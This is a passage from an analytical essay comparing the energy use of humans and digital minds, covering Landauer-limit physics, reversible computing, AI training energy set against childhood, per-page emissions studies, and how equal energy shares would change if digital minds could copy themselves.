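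Sharma estimates that the brain is about six orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than the Landauer limit allows. He compares the brain's operations per joule with the number of bits that a joule could erase, but warns that the two are not strictly comparable. If each of the brain's 10¹⁶ operations per second erased 1,000 bits, the minimum power would be 0.03 watts, and the brain's 20 watts would be only about 700 times that.

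*Brain Efficiency* makes the most detailed case that the brain is near a practical limit. For wiring, it assumes that a signal needs a minimum amount of energy per nanometre, as it would in a row of tiny switches, and calculates that the brain's connections need about 1 watt. For synapses, it assumes that some multiply with about 8 bits of precision, or 256 levels. A synapse does this with a flow of charged particles, and random variation in a flow of *N* particles is about √*N*, so telling 256 levels apart takes about 256², or 65,000, particles (the essay rounds this to 100,000). Across the whole brain, this needs between 0.1 and 1 watt. The essay assumes that the brain uses 10 watts for such work and concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

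The argument applies to machines built on the same principles as the brain. The essay acknowledges that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, and that optical links and superconducting wires can send signals with less energy, though it considers them impractical over short distances. Even if its numbers are right, an artificial brain could run on a watt or two, which is about what the digital minds in Shulman and Bostrom's example would need if we count only food as the human's energy use.

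Ma and Guo give the highest estimate, calculating that the brain could reach up to 79% of the efficiency that Landauer's principle allows. For a 20-watt brain to reach 79% while performing their 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, each operation would have to erase about 850 bits. A digital multiplier might erase that many, but it is hard to see why a synapse would. The result shows only that their model of the brain is consistent with the second law of thermodynamics, though they take it as support for the model. A model with a thousandth as many operations per second would also be consistent with that law.

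Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the number of bits the brain could erase per second is far higher than the number of operations per second a computer would need to match the brain. That view seems better supported, because Ma and Guo's estimate of the brain's computing is about 60 times the top of Carlsmith's range, and the argument in *Brain Efficiency* concerns one family of designs. But nobody has measured how many bits a synapse erases, so we don't know how far the brain is from the Landauer limit.

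### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit would set no minimum on the energy used by a computer that erased nothing. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Rolf Landauer considered building a machine that never deleted data, but gave up because the accumulated data would soon fill its memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear that data without erasing it. The computer runs a calculation forward, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backward until its memory returns to its starting state.

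Every step has to be reversible for this to work, and ordinary logic isn't. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) points out that when the output is 0, the inputs can't be determined from it. Reversible gates keep enough information to reconstruct their inputs.

The circuits also have to recover their electrical energy. An ordinary chip charges a wire suddenly, which wastes ½*cV*² as heat, where *c* is the capacitance of the wire and *V* the voltage. The speed makes no difference to this loss. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, describes circuits that raise the voltage gradually over a time *τ* instead, and then let the charge flow back to the power supply. The loss is then

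*E = (rc/τ)·cV²*

where *r* is the resistance. Doubling *τ* halves the energy wasted on each operation and so cuts the power to a quarter. The gain doesn't continue forever, because transistors leak a little current all the time, and a slower operation gives them longer to leak. A digital mind on such hardware could save energy by thinking more slowly, down to some best speed.

Thornton also explains why reversible logic could be useful long before chips approach the Landauer limit. Switching in today's chips takes about a million times as much energy as the limit, so the minimum heat from erasing a bit is trivial by comparison. But when an energy-recovering circuit erases a bit, it has no path to return the charge, so it loses the full switching energy. Reversible logic can prevent this larger loss.

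Reversing a computation takes extra steps, and many more when memory is limited. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, worked out when a computer should reverse and when it should erase. Suppose it can store four checkpoints (saved copies of its whole state), and erasing one takes eight times as much energy as a reversible step. If it erases each old checkpoint immediately, each step of progress uses 1 + 8 = 9 units of energy, where one unit is the energy of a reversible step. The best schedule makes nine reversible moves, some of them backward, to advance four steps, and then erases one checkpoint. That uses 17 units, or 4.25 per step. If erasing a checkpoint takes no more energy than a reversible step, reversing saves nothing, and the computer should erase every old checkpoint immediately. A computer that never erases can double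 the length of its calculation by adding one checkpoint, but the number of moves nearly triples.

The hardware is at an early stage. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Ice River, a test chip from the company Vaire, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation. Vaire told eeNews Europe that it kept the logic on its first chip simple, with shift registers and adders, and put more effort into the part that recycles energy. A 30% saving would reduce a 10-kilowatt brain-equivalent to 7 kilowatts.

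In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have made energy-recovering test chips. Many worked as expected, but none became complex enough to sell. He blames the inductors, the coils that store the recovered energy between clock ticks, because ordinary ones lose too much of it. He proposes superconducting inductors and calculates that they could serve a chip that now uses 14 watts. An AI chip such as the B200 would need hundreds of layers of them.

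Loss (2026), in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, proposes a more radical device that computes by rotating the spins of particles at 4 K. He calculates that a gate with the losses assumed for an existing device would use about 100 times the Landauer limit at that temperature, and that improvements he considers within reach could bring it below the limit. The limit is 75 times lower at 4 K than at room temperature, but refrigeration multiplies the energy used by about 1,000, so a gate without those improvements would use about 1,300 times the room-temperature limit. That is less than the best ordinary gates use, but nobody has built a computer this way.

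If it keeps learning about the world, even an ideal reversible mind with a finite memory must eventually erase information as fast as it learns. If it took in ten million bits per second and later erased them all, the minimum power for erasure would be 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts, a trillionth of the 0.03 watts for the irreversible version. The Landauer limit would then no longer determine how much energy the mind uses.

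### Cooling, idle chips and manufacture

The 485 watts for a decent human life include buildings and manufactured goods, so a fair comparison has to count the building that houses a digital mind's chips, the factory that made them and the time they stand idle.

The electricity used for cooling, power conversion and networks is fairly easy to include. Sharma reports that a typical data centre uses 1.2 to 1.5 times as much electricity as its computers alone. His figure of 10¹² operations per joule already includes part of this overhead, so multiplying the 10 kilowatts by 1.5 would count that part twice. A calculation that starts from a chip's advertised efficiency needs the full correction.

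How to count the energy used by idle hardware depends on whether the hardware is reserved for one digital mind. Suppose a chip draws 1,000 watts when working and 300 when waiting, and works half of the time. It draws 650 watts on average, of which 500 goes to useful computing, so each operation takes 30% more energy than it would on a chip that was always busy. If the operator reserved the chip for one mind, the idle energy belongs in that mind's share, much as the energy used to heat an empty bedroom belongs in a household's. If other minds could have used the chip in the meantime, it makes more sense to divide the idle energy among them all.

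We can spread the energy of manufacture over a chip's lifetime, as Millward-Hopkins and colleagues did for household goods. Each 1,000 kilowatt-hours used to make a chip that lasts five years adds 23 watts to its average power. A chip that draws a kilowatt uses about 44,000 kilowatt-hours over those five years, so making it would have to take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours to be comparable to running it. The same method applies to the chip's share of the building and the cooling plant, which usually last longer.

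Like the 485 watts, these figures count electricity as it reaches the user. If we counted fuel instead, a 10-kilowatt brain-equivalent would require 33 kilowatts of fuel at the 30% power station efficiency in MacKay's example. The human total would rise by less, because only part of it is electricity.

Near the Landauer limit, manufacturing would account for a much larger share of a digital mind's energy use than it does today. Spread over five years, each kilowatt-hour spent on making the hardware adds 0.023 watts, about three-quarters of the 0.03 watts needed to run the brain-equivalent. Making chips more efficient would then save very little energy unless they also took far less energy to make or lasted for centuries.

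## Should the energy of growing up and of training a model count?

In February 2026 an interviewer in New Delhi asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about the electricity that AI uses. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he replied. He said a person needs about 20 years of life, and all the food eaten in that time, to get smart. He added that the 100 billion people who have ever lived had to learn to escape predators and work out science before anyone alive today could exist.

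Altman argued for leaving both kinds of training out. He thought the fair comparison was between a human answering a question and a model that has already been trained, and he said that on that basis AI has "probably" caught up (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). But he accepted that people could reasonably worry about AI's total energy use (Ammon News, *Sam Altman would like remind you that humans use a lot*).

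He may well be right about short questions. In 2025 he said the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, which a 100-watt human body uses in 12 seconds, and few people can write a useful answer that fast. Harder questions take far more. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites measurements of more than 33 watt-hours for a long prompt to a model that reasons at length before answering. A human body uses that much in about 20 minutes.

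The critics mostly objected to the comparison itself. Wong (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* that to "train a human" is to live a life, and he found it sad to put a product on the same level. Landymore replied in *Sam Altman Fumes That It Takes Longer to Train a Human* that the energy people use at least keeps somebody fed and warm. He also asked why AI companies don't publish their energy bills if their systems are so efficient.

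### A childhood and a training run in megawatt-hours

Twenty years is about 175,000 hours. At 100 watts, a growing person's body uses about 17.5 megawatt-hours in that time. The true figure is slightly lower, since small children eat less. At the world-average footprint of about 2,400 watts, including food, the total is about 420 megawatt-hours.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Epoch multiplied 246 million chip-hours by the 700 watts that each Nvidia chip can draw. It doubled the result to include the other equipment in the servers, added a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and assumed that the average draw was three-quarters of the peak. The number of chip-hours is uncertain because it rests largely on vague public statements by xAI.

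By this estimate, the training run took as much energy as 17,700 childhoods if we count only the children's food, or about 740 at the world-average footprint. The second figure understates the model's energy use, because most of a childhood's 420 megawatt-hours is fuel, while the run's 310 gigawatt-hours is electricity. If that electricity came from gas turbines with 30% efficiency, the run burned about 1,000 gigawatt-hours of gas, enough for nearly 2,500 childhoods. Newer models probably take more, since the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

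Training a smaller model takes much closer to the energy of a human upbringing. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a human body uses about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years, as much as training a model with 10 billion parameters. He counts the whole body because all of it may help to gather what the brain learns from. Training BLOOM, an older model with more than ten times as many parameters, took 433 megawatt-hours, almost exactly the energy used in one childhood at the world-average footprint.

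Both totals also depend on how far back we count. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of the computing that AI companies use for research and development. The rest goes to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. If xAI is similar, counting all of it would at least quadruple the figure for Grok 4. For a human, we could add the energy used by parents and teachers.

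Counting the 100 billion ancestors Altman mentions would add little to a person's total. If they lived for 30 years on average and used 100 watts each, their energy divided among the 8 billion people now alive comes to about 330 megawatt-hours per person, less than one modern childhood uses. Language models also learn from what those people discovered and wrote, so if the ancestors' energy counts towards a human's total, it counts towards a model's too.

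### Dividing a one-off cost

To compare one-off energy use with ongoing energy use, we have to spread the one-off amount over something, just as batching spreads the energy of reading a model's parameters over many conversations. We could spread it over years of life, completed tasks or copies of a program, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which.

Spreading the energy of a childhood over 60 years of adult life adds 33 watts to the adult's power use if we count only food, and 800 watts if we count the full 420 megawatt-hours. But if we count shares from birth, we shouldn't add this energy to the adult's share, because we have already counted it as the child's.

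A developer can divide the energy of one training run among any number of copies. The table divides the 310 gigawatt-hours among different numbers of copies, each running for ten years.

| Copies | Training energy per copy | Added to each copy's power use | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 gigawatt-hours | 3.5 megawatts | |
| 740 | 420 megawatt-hours | 4.8 kilowatts | A childhood at the world-average footprint |
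| 17,700 | 17.5 megawatt-hours | 200 watts | The food for a childhood |
| 1,000,000 | 310 kilowatt-hours | 3.5 watts | |

When a million copies share the energy used for training, it adds little to the total for a digital mind that draws 10 kilowatts, though it would still be the larger part of the total for one that runs on one watt. Each human adult needs a separate childhood, and a million childhoods take 420 terawatt-hours at the world-average footprint, over 1,300 times as much as the training run. People share some of the energy used for learning, since one teacher can serve thirty children and one textbook can serve thousands. But nobody can copy a grown body, and the energy a digital mind uses to learn after copying likewise counts toward its own total.

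Averaging is odd because halving the number of copies would double each one's share of the training energy without changing anything about its own life. We could instead assign each copy only the energy that its own existence adds. The first copy would then be assigned all 310 gigawatt-hours of training energy, and later copies none. That seems worse, because the copies may be identical and the order in which they started is arbitrary.

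The training energy per answer depends just as much on the number of answers it is spread over. *Expert Assessment* puts ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If a model with that traffic had taken as much energy to train as Grok 4, its training energy would come to 0.34 watt-hours per prompt over a year of use, which happens to equal Altman's figure for answering one. If a better model replaced it after a month, the training energy would be about 4 watt-hours per prompt. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

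### Comparing humans and AI by the page

The best-known comparison of humans and AI on the same task measures carbon emissions instead of energy. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) concluded that AI systems emit 130 to 1,500 times less than a human per page of text.

For ChatGPT, they assumed that OpenAI retrained the model every month and that it answered 300 million queries in between. Training then came to 1.84 grams of carbon dioxide per query and running the model to 0.38 grams, a total of about 2.2 grams. They left out the engineers who built the system, just as they left out the human writer's parents. For the human, they took a writing speed of 300 words an hour, which a magazine had attributed to Mark Twain, and charged the writer's average emissions from all activities for the time a 250-word page takes. That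 gave 1,400 grams for an American and 180 for an Indian. (Dividing 1,400 by 2.2 gives about 640, though the ratio they report for this comparison is 1,100.)

More than 80% of ChatGPT's emissions came from training, so the result depends heavily on the guess about how many queries it handled. At 3 million queries a month, each query's share of the training emissions would have been 184 grams, and ChatGPT would have lost its advantage over the Indian writer. In fact its traffic grew enormously, which favours the AI.

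What AI is compared with matters as much. Tomlinson told UC Irvine (2023) that AI is "a train wreck" next to a word processor, but he thought a human collaborator was the proper comparison. Cheung, Kaul and colleagues (2025) made nearly the comparison he rejected. They studied programmers solving coding problems with and without a language model. For the unaided programmer, they counted only the energy of a laptop drawing about 4 watts. For the model, they counted its queries and a share of the 50 gigawatt-hours used in training, spread over 5.68 billion queries. Coding with the model had a footprint about 33 times as large as coding without it.

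Their estimate spreads the training energy over 5.68 billion queries, which adds 8.8 watt-hours to each, enough to run the laptop for more than two hours. But ChatGPT handles that many queries in little more than two days, at 2.5 billion a day. Spread over a year of queries at that rate, the same training would add about 0.05 watt-hours to each.

In *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (2024), Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out both the model's training and the human's education, much as Altman later proposed. They estimated that Llama-3-70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, uses 0.0195 kilowatt-hours to write a 500-word page, including the data centre's cooling. A human writing at Twain's speed takes an hour and 40 minutes. For the human's energy, they counted home electricity use during that time, and also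 gave a figure based on all American energy use. The table adds figures for three narrower boundaries, using the same page and writing speed.

| What we charge to the human writer | Kilowatt-hours per page | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|
| All energy use per person, United States | 16.8 | 860 times as much |
| Home electricity, United States | 0.85 | 44 times as much |
| Food for the whole body, at 100 watts | 0.17 | 9 times as much |
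| Home electricity, India | 0.066 | 3.4 times as much |
| Food for the brain alone, at 20 watts | 0.033 | 1.7 times as much |
| Only a 4-watt laptop | 0.007 | About a third as much |

Every row uses the same writer and page, apart from the country, yet the human's result ranges from 860 times worse than the model's to three times better.

### Can we charge a whole life to a page?

Ren and colleagues defend the wide boundary by arguing that an employer is "renting a portion of that person's life". Companies don't pay people only for the calories they burn while typing, so Ren and colleagues think environmental accounts shouldn't count only those calories either. But a full-time wage for 40 hours has to support a worker through all 168 hours of the week. If the job is responsible for the worker's whole life, each hour of writing should count as 4.2 hours of living, and the ratio of 860 would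 rise to about 3,600. Ren and colleagues count only the hours spent writing, and their argument doesn't justify that limit.

In *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*, published by the International Society for Industrial Ecology, Stefan Pauliuk considered this method the largest flaw in Tomlinson and colleagues' paper. A person's average footprint includes holidays, home heating and public services, none of which helps to write a page. He would have accepted counting the writer's food and office space. He also doubted that one AI page replaces one human page, because people generate several versions and pick one. Pauliuk still expected AI to have a much smaller footprint than a human writer.

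His objection is stronger if we ask what changes when a model writes the page instead. The writer still eats and heats the house. Little energy is saved apart from what the laptop and perhaps the commute would have used, and the writer may spend the free afternoon driving to the coast. Tomlinson and colleagues note that freed time may have environmental costs. The whole-life figure would measure a real saving only if all of that energy use depended on the job. An Antarctic research station deciding whether to bring in another writer could reasonably count all the food and heating the newcomer would need there. A country can't count its residents' energy this way, because they live there whether or not anyone needs their writing.

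### The cost of an answer and the claim to live

Energy per page can help a publisher choose between a writer and a model. But it doesn't show how much energy the writer should receive, because people aren't kept alive just to write pages or answer questions. A retired teacher and a newborn baby both use energy without writing any pages, and neither has a weaker claim to food and warmth for that reason.

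Wong's complaint is right on this point. Altman described childhood as what it takes "before you get smart". But if a child dies at ten, the energy that fed and warmed her was not wasted, because it supported ten years of her life.

The same holds for a digital mind with interests of its own. If it became worse at writing reports, its owner might have less reason to run it, but its interest in continuing to exist would not shrink. If a language model has no interests, it has no claim to energy for its own sake, however little energy its answers take. A finding that AI writes a page with a thousandth of a human writer's emissions is therefore no reason to transfer any fraction of a human's share to the AI.

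The energy used in childhood and training matters to fair shares mainly when the decision to spend it is still open. A society with 310 gigawatt-hours to spare could train a new mind or raise 740 children to adulthood, and it should count the full energy each would take before choosing. Once the minds and the adults exist, that energy has been spent, and a division of energy can only meet their needs from then on.

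Someone who wants equal shares over whole lives would disagree and count past energy too. That is reasonable for a childhood, since the child benefited from the food and the warm house. It is less reasonable for a training run if no mind had any experiences until the run was over, because then nobody benefited from the energy at the time. If the mind was already aware during training, some of that energy supported its early life and belongs in its share. Even then, it seems harsh to give a mind less today because its developer trained it wastefully, since the mind had no say in how it was trained.

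Later training can be part of a digital mind's upkeep. If it needs retraining to keep understanding a changing world, its share should include that energy, just as a child's share should include schooling. If the developer retrains it only to make it more profitable, the energy should be charged to the developer.

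## What would equal energy shares give humans and digital minds?

If we leave out past energy, we can compare the power a human and a digital mind each need from now on. For the human, the table below uses four of the boundaries already described: the body alone, a decent life with the best technology, and the world-average and American footprints with food included. For the digital mind, it uses a brain-equivalent on 2026 hardware, a machine as efficient as the brain, and a rough floor near the Landauer limit. Each entry is the number of digital minds that could run on one human's energy.

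| One human's energy | At 10 kilowatts per digital mind (2026) | At 20 watts (brain efficiency) | At 0.03 watts (near the limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 watts (body) | 0.01 | 5 | 3,300 |
| 500 watts (decent life) | 0.05 | 25 | 17,000 |
| 2,400 watts (world average) | 0.24 | 120 | 80,000 |
| 9,000 watts (American average) | 0.9 | 450 | 300,000 |

On 2026 hardware, a digital mind needs more energy than a human in every row. A kilowatt-hour covers 25 minutes of an average human life but runs a 10-kilowatt digital mind for only six minutes. If the two had equal shares of 2,400 watts today, the digital mind could think at only about a quarter of human speed. The same kilowatt-hour would run a digital mind for 50 hours on hardware as efficient as the brain, and for almost four years on hardware near the Landauer limit.

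### When does the digital mind become cheaper?

A digital mind draws *C/η* watts, its operations per second divided by its hardware's operations per joule, so it becomes cheaper than a human who uses *H* watts once the hardware's efficiency passes

*η = C/H*

The next table applies this to a mind that needs 10¹⁶ operations per second, starting from an efficiency of 10¹² operations per joule in 2026. The last column assumes that efficiency keeps improving by about 40% a year, the rate given in Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026).

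| Human boundary | Efficiency at which the order reverses (operations per joule) | Improvement needed | Years at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 watts | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.1 times | Less than 1 |
| 2,400 watts | 4.2 × 10¹² | 4.2 times | 4 |
| 500 watts | 2 × 10¹³ | 20 times | 9 |
| 100 watts | 10¹⁴ | 100 times | 14 |

Sharma extrapolates, rather than predicts, three possible efficiencies for 2035, at which a brain-equivalent would run on 1,000, 100 or 10 watts. At 1,000 watts, it would use less power than the average human's present energy footprint, but more than a decent life would require with the best technology. At 10 watts, it would use half as much power as a human brain.

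Each factor of ten in *C* moves these dates by about seven years. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a single H100, an Nvidia chip that draws 700 watts, may already do as much computing as a brain. If so, a digital mind already uses less power than the average human. Shiller points out that much of the brain looks after the body or processes sensory input, and that people born with only one cerebral hemisphere can function normally. He suggests that the parts needed for a mind might perform only 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ operations per second, which would take 10 to 100 watts on 2026 hardware. His smallest benchmark, a language model with 7 billion parameters that processes 100 tokens a second, would draw about 1.4 watts. The average human's energy could run 1,700 of them, though it is unclear whether a model that small could be a mind.

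Estimates of the power a computer would need to match a brain can differ by a factor of a billion. Sharma's figure is 10 kilowatts, but in 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the brain's abilities would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of all the power humanity uses. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, complained that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy they need "will give you any answer you want", and worked backwards from Krauss's figure. Computers then in use took an average of 25 billionths of a joule per operation, so 10 terawatts implied 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. That is 40,000 times Sharma's estimate for a brain. The remaining factor of 25,000 is the difference in efficiency between the average computer of that time and the AI hardware of 2026.

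The near-limit column is the least certain, because nobody knows how many bits a mind has to erase. The 0.03-watt figure is based on 1,000 erasures for each of 10¹⁶ operations. Ma and Guo assume only 128 per operation but many more operations, and get a floor of 2.37 watts. At that power, the average human's energy would run about 1,000 digital minds instead of 80,000. (They compare that floor with the roughly 3 watts the brain uses for computing and communication, not with its full 20.) At the other extreme, Sandberg cites a simple model of neurons that loses about one bit each time a neuron fires. For a whole brain that comes to 10¹¹ bits per second, which would take only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts to erase. He calls this a very weak bound. Under any of these assumptions the digital mind uses far less energy than the human, but the ratio could be a thousand or a trillion.

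### Testing the month-for-a-year example

In Shulman and Bostrom's example, a month of one human's energy supports ten digital minds for a year, so each digital mind must draw 1/120 of the human's power. If the human uses the world average of 2,400 watts, each digital mind must run on 20 watts, the power of a brain. Shulman and Bostrom don't say where their numbers come from, and the match with the brain may be a coincidence. Still, the example needs no exotic physics if the human's whole energy footprint counts. If only the body's 100 watts count, each digital mind must run on 0.8 watts, which requires hardware 24 times as efficient as a brain.

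The example is off by a factor of 500 on 2026 hardware. The average human uses about 1.75 megawatt-hours of energy a month, which would run one 10-kilowatt digital mind for a week. Running ten of them for a year would take 876 megawatt-hours, enough to support the human for more than 41 years. To make the example true, hardware would have to reach 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, which would take 18 years if efficiency improved by 40% a year. If a mind needs only 10¹⁵ operations per second, 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule would be enough, about twice the peak that Nvidia advertises for its R200.

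The figures of 2,400 and 20 watts don't cover the same things. The human's total includes homes, vehicles and the heat that power stations waste, while the digital mind's 20 watts covers only a bare processor. Cooling and power conversion add half as much again, bringing the digital mind to 30 watts of electricity. A power station with 30% efficiency would burn 100 watts of fuel to supply that. The ratio then falls from 120 to 24, and a month of the human's energy would run ten digital minds for about ten weeks instead of a year. With solar or wind power, which burns no fuel, the ratio is 80.

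In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers raises the more basic objection that Shulman and Bostrom call cheap digital subsistence "plausible" but cite no source and give little argument for it beyond an implicit appeal to the falling cost of computer hardware. He suspects that people who speculate about the future often assume the point without checking it.

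He is right about the paper, and direct evidence is still scarce. Nobody can measure the energy use of a working human brain emulation, because none exists. Researchers have not yet emulated even a fish's brain. The larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and is transparent, so researchers can watch most of its brain at work. Even so, simulations of it generally don't cover the whole brain, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

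There is better indirect evidence that digital minds could use little energy. The human brain runs on 20 watts, and the Landauer limit allows far less. Sandberg adds that a machine need not copy how the brain works. A person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer does it in microseconds because it handles the items directly instead of through billions of neural firings. A digital mind designed from scratch might therefore need much less computing than a brain emulation. It might also need more, if minds turn out to depend on details that current estimates leave out. Low-energy digital minds are a reasonable long-run forecast, but that forecast is a poor basis for dividing this year's electricity.

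### What happens when we count sunlight

The gap between humans and digital minds grows much larger if we count the sunlight needed to produce their food and electricity. At the earlier rates of 4,000 joules of sunlight for a joule of food and five for a joule of electricity, a human body's 100 watts requires 400,000 watts of sunlight, while a digital mind's 20 watts requires 100. The human then uses 4,000 times as much energy as the digital mind, up from five times.

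A digital mind on 2026 hardware uses more energy than a person but needs less sunlight. Generating its 10 kilowatts of electricity takes 50 kilowatts of sunlight, an eighth of what grows one person's food. Including the other 485 watts that a decent human life requires hardly changes the comparison, because supplying them as electricity would add only about 2.4 kilowatts of sunlight.

Recording the land separately gives the same ratios in more familiar units. The human has about 2,000 square metres of cropland, a 10-kilowatt digital mind needs 250 square metres of panels, and a 20-watt one needs half a square metre. But panels can stand in a desert where no wheat grows, so a digital mind that uses 250 square metres of the Sahara does not reduce anyone's food supply.

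### Equal shares when minds can copy themselves

So far the comparison has been between one human and one digital mind. If shares are equal per head, the number of heads matters just as much. With a total power supply *P*, a human population *N_h* and a digital population *N_d*, each share is

*S = P/(N_h + N_d)*

Sharma puts the world's energy use at about 2 × 10¹³ watts and its population at 8.1 billion, which gives 2,470 watts per person if only humans get a share. The table adds digital minds but keeps total energy the same.

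| Digital minds | Equal share per head | What the share could do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,470 watts | Support present average consumption |
| 8.1 billion | 1,235 watts | Support a decent life with the technology of 2020 |
| 32 billion | 500 watts | Support a decent life only with the most efficient technology |
| 192 billion | 100 watts | Feed a human body and nothing else |
| 1 trillion | 20 watts | Supply a fifth of the food a body needs, or run one brain-efficient machine |
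| 670 trillion | 0.03 watts | Run one digital mind near the Landauer limit |

With a trillion digital minds, an equal share would give each human the equivalent of about 410 kilocalories a day. Humans would starve, while a digital mind running on hardware as efficient as the brain would have all the power it needed. Many people would lack the energy for a decent life with far fewer digital minds. With 2020 technology, a decent life took up to 1,110 watts per person in some countries, and equal shares would fall below that level at about 10 billion digital minds.

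Adding thirty-two billion humans would reduce everyone's share to 500 watts, just as adding that many digital minds would. Mathers makes a related point when he accuses Shulman and Bostrom of conflating two claims, that digital minds will be numerous and that each will get more out of a given amount of resources. Population growth alone is enough to shrink the shares, but because digital minds need so little energy, their population can keep growing after the share has become too small for a human to live on.

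It also determines whether so many minds could run at all. At 10 kilowatts each, the world's entire energy supply would run only 2 billion brain-equivalents at human speed. A trillion would need 10¹⁶ watts, 500 times as much as humanity uses. If a mind's power use fell in proportion to its speed, one that needs 10 kilowatts at human speed could run on a 500-watt share at a twentieth of that speed, taking 20 days to experience one day. A human can't make a day's food last 20 days by slowing down.

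Shiller estimates how many AI systems people will want as friends, assistants, workers and so on, counting those with traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. He leaves open whether they would feel anything. For 2050, his forecasts total 1.3 billion if we add up the medians for each category, 12 billion if we add up the means, and 91 billion if every category reaches the top of its range at once. If these systems and 9.7 billion humans shared today's energy supply equally, each would get about 1,810, 920 or 200 watts, respectively. Only the highest total takes humans below 500 watts.

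Caviola and Saad's respondents expected faster growth. They assumed for this question that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answer was that digital minds would match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of its creation, and of a trillion humans within ten. If each mind had a human's capacity, a trillion of them would bring equal shares down to 20 watts. But fewer minds with larger capacities could produce the same total. A few respondents expected that reaching that total would take centuries.

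Neither forecast considers that an equal-shares rule would encourage digital minds to copy themselves. Shiller acknowledges that his method leaves out AI systems that are free to reproduce, which could lead to very large numbers. If 40 billion claimants each had 500 watts and a digital mind that runs on 20 watts copied itself, the copy would bring in another 500 watts, and everyone else would lose about 12 billionths of a watt. Each mind would gain by copying itself until a share fell to the 20 watts a copy needs, at which point there would be about a trillion minds. One mind could become a trillion in four rounds if each mind made a thousand copies per round and there were enough chips to run them.

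This is the energy version of Shulman and Bostrom's argument about a universal basic income. Shulman later told 80,000 Hours that if 10 billion humans divided the income from the world's natural resources, they would all be rich, but if they had to divide it with a trillion AI systems, and then with a billion trillion, the payment would soon be too small to keep a human alive. He adds that selection would speed this up, because systems that spend their income on copying themselves would become a growing part of the population. Paying the stipend in joules would protect people from changes in the price of energy but wouldn't limit the number of recipients.

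### A million watts each

More energy would postpone the problem. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that harvesting 5 or 10% of the 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reaches the Earth would give each person about a million watts, and that people could not use much more than this on Earth without overheating it. A million watts is over 400 times the present average per person. It could run 50,000 brain-equivalents at 20 watts each or 10,000 human-sized robots at 100 watts each, but only 100 brain-equivalents on 2026 hardware.

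Shulman was estimating how much work machines could do for each person, so in his calculation the million watts belong to the human. If the 50,000 brain-equivalents are minds with equal claims, 50,001 parties divide the million watts, and the human again gets 20 watts. The human gets no more energy than before the supply grew 500-fold, because the digital population grew 500-fold too.

At 10¹⁶ watts, equal shares fall below 500 watts above 20 trillion claimants and below 100 watts above 100 trillion. Those are huge populations, but a single round of copying that made a thousand copies of each digital mind would more than cancel the 500-fold increase in energy. Shulman notes that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much energy as the Earth can use. A little over three such rounds would cancel that increase too.

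### Turning joules into subjective time

A digital mind can also use a large share without copying itself, by running faster. If it runs at *s* times human speed, it performs *s·C* operations per second and draws *s·C/η* watts. In each second of clock time it lives through *s* seconds of subjective time. Dividing subjective time by energy gives

*s/(s·C/η) = η/C*

If efficiency doesn't change with speed, a joule gives a digital mind the same amount of subjective time however fast it runs. On hardware as efficient as the human brain, a subjective second takes 20 joules whether it lasts a second or a thousandth of a second by the clock. Running faster lets one mind turn more joules into experience each year. With 2,400 watts, a mind on this hardware could run at 120 times human speed and live through 80 subjective years in eight months. A human who receives 2,400 watts instead of 500 can have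 a warmer house and travel further, but can't fit more subjective time into a year.

The same 2,400 watts could run 120 copies at human speed, for the same total of 120 subjective years per calendar year. Running one mind faster doesn't add claimants, so everyone else's equal share stays the same. It also benefits a mind that already exists. Shulman and Bostrom note that this matters to people who think we should make existing beings better off but have no duty to create new ones.

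They expect subjective time to rise almost in proportion to spending at low speeds, and further increases to become more expensive as hardware approaches its limits. The energy-recovering circuits described earlier would reach that point sooner. Doubling their speed takes four times the power, so 120 times the power makes them only about 11 times as fast. The owner of a 2,400-watt share would then get far more subjective time from 120 slow copies than from one fast mind.

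Shulman has also imagined minds that run a million times faster than humans and so experience a million subjective years per calendar year. If the hardware were as energy-efficient as the brain and running faster took no extra energy per computation, one such mind would draw 20 megawatts, equal to the million-watt budgets of 20 people.

Shulman and Bostrom think subjective time is the right measure of how much a being gains from a longer life. One consideration raised in Caviola and Saad's survey was that welfare might instead depend on how long an experience lasts by the clock. In that case, a mind running at 120 times human speed would get one year's benefit from each calendar year, and 119 of every 120 joules it used would add nothing to its welfare.

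## Is a joule a neutral unit between humans and digital minds?

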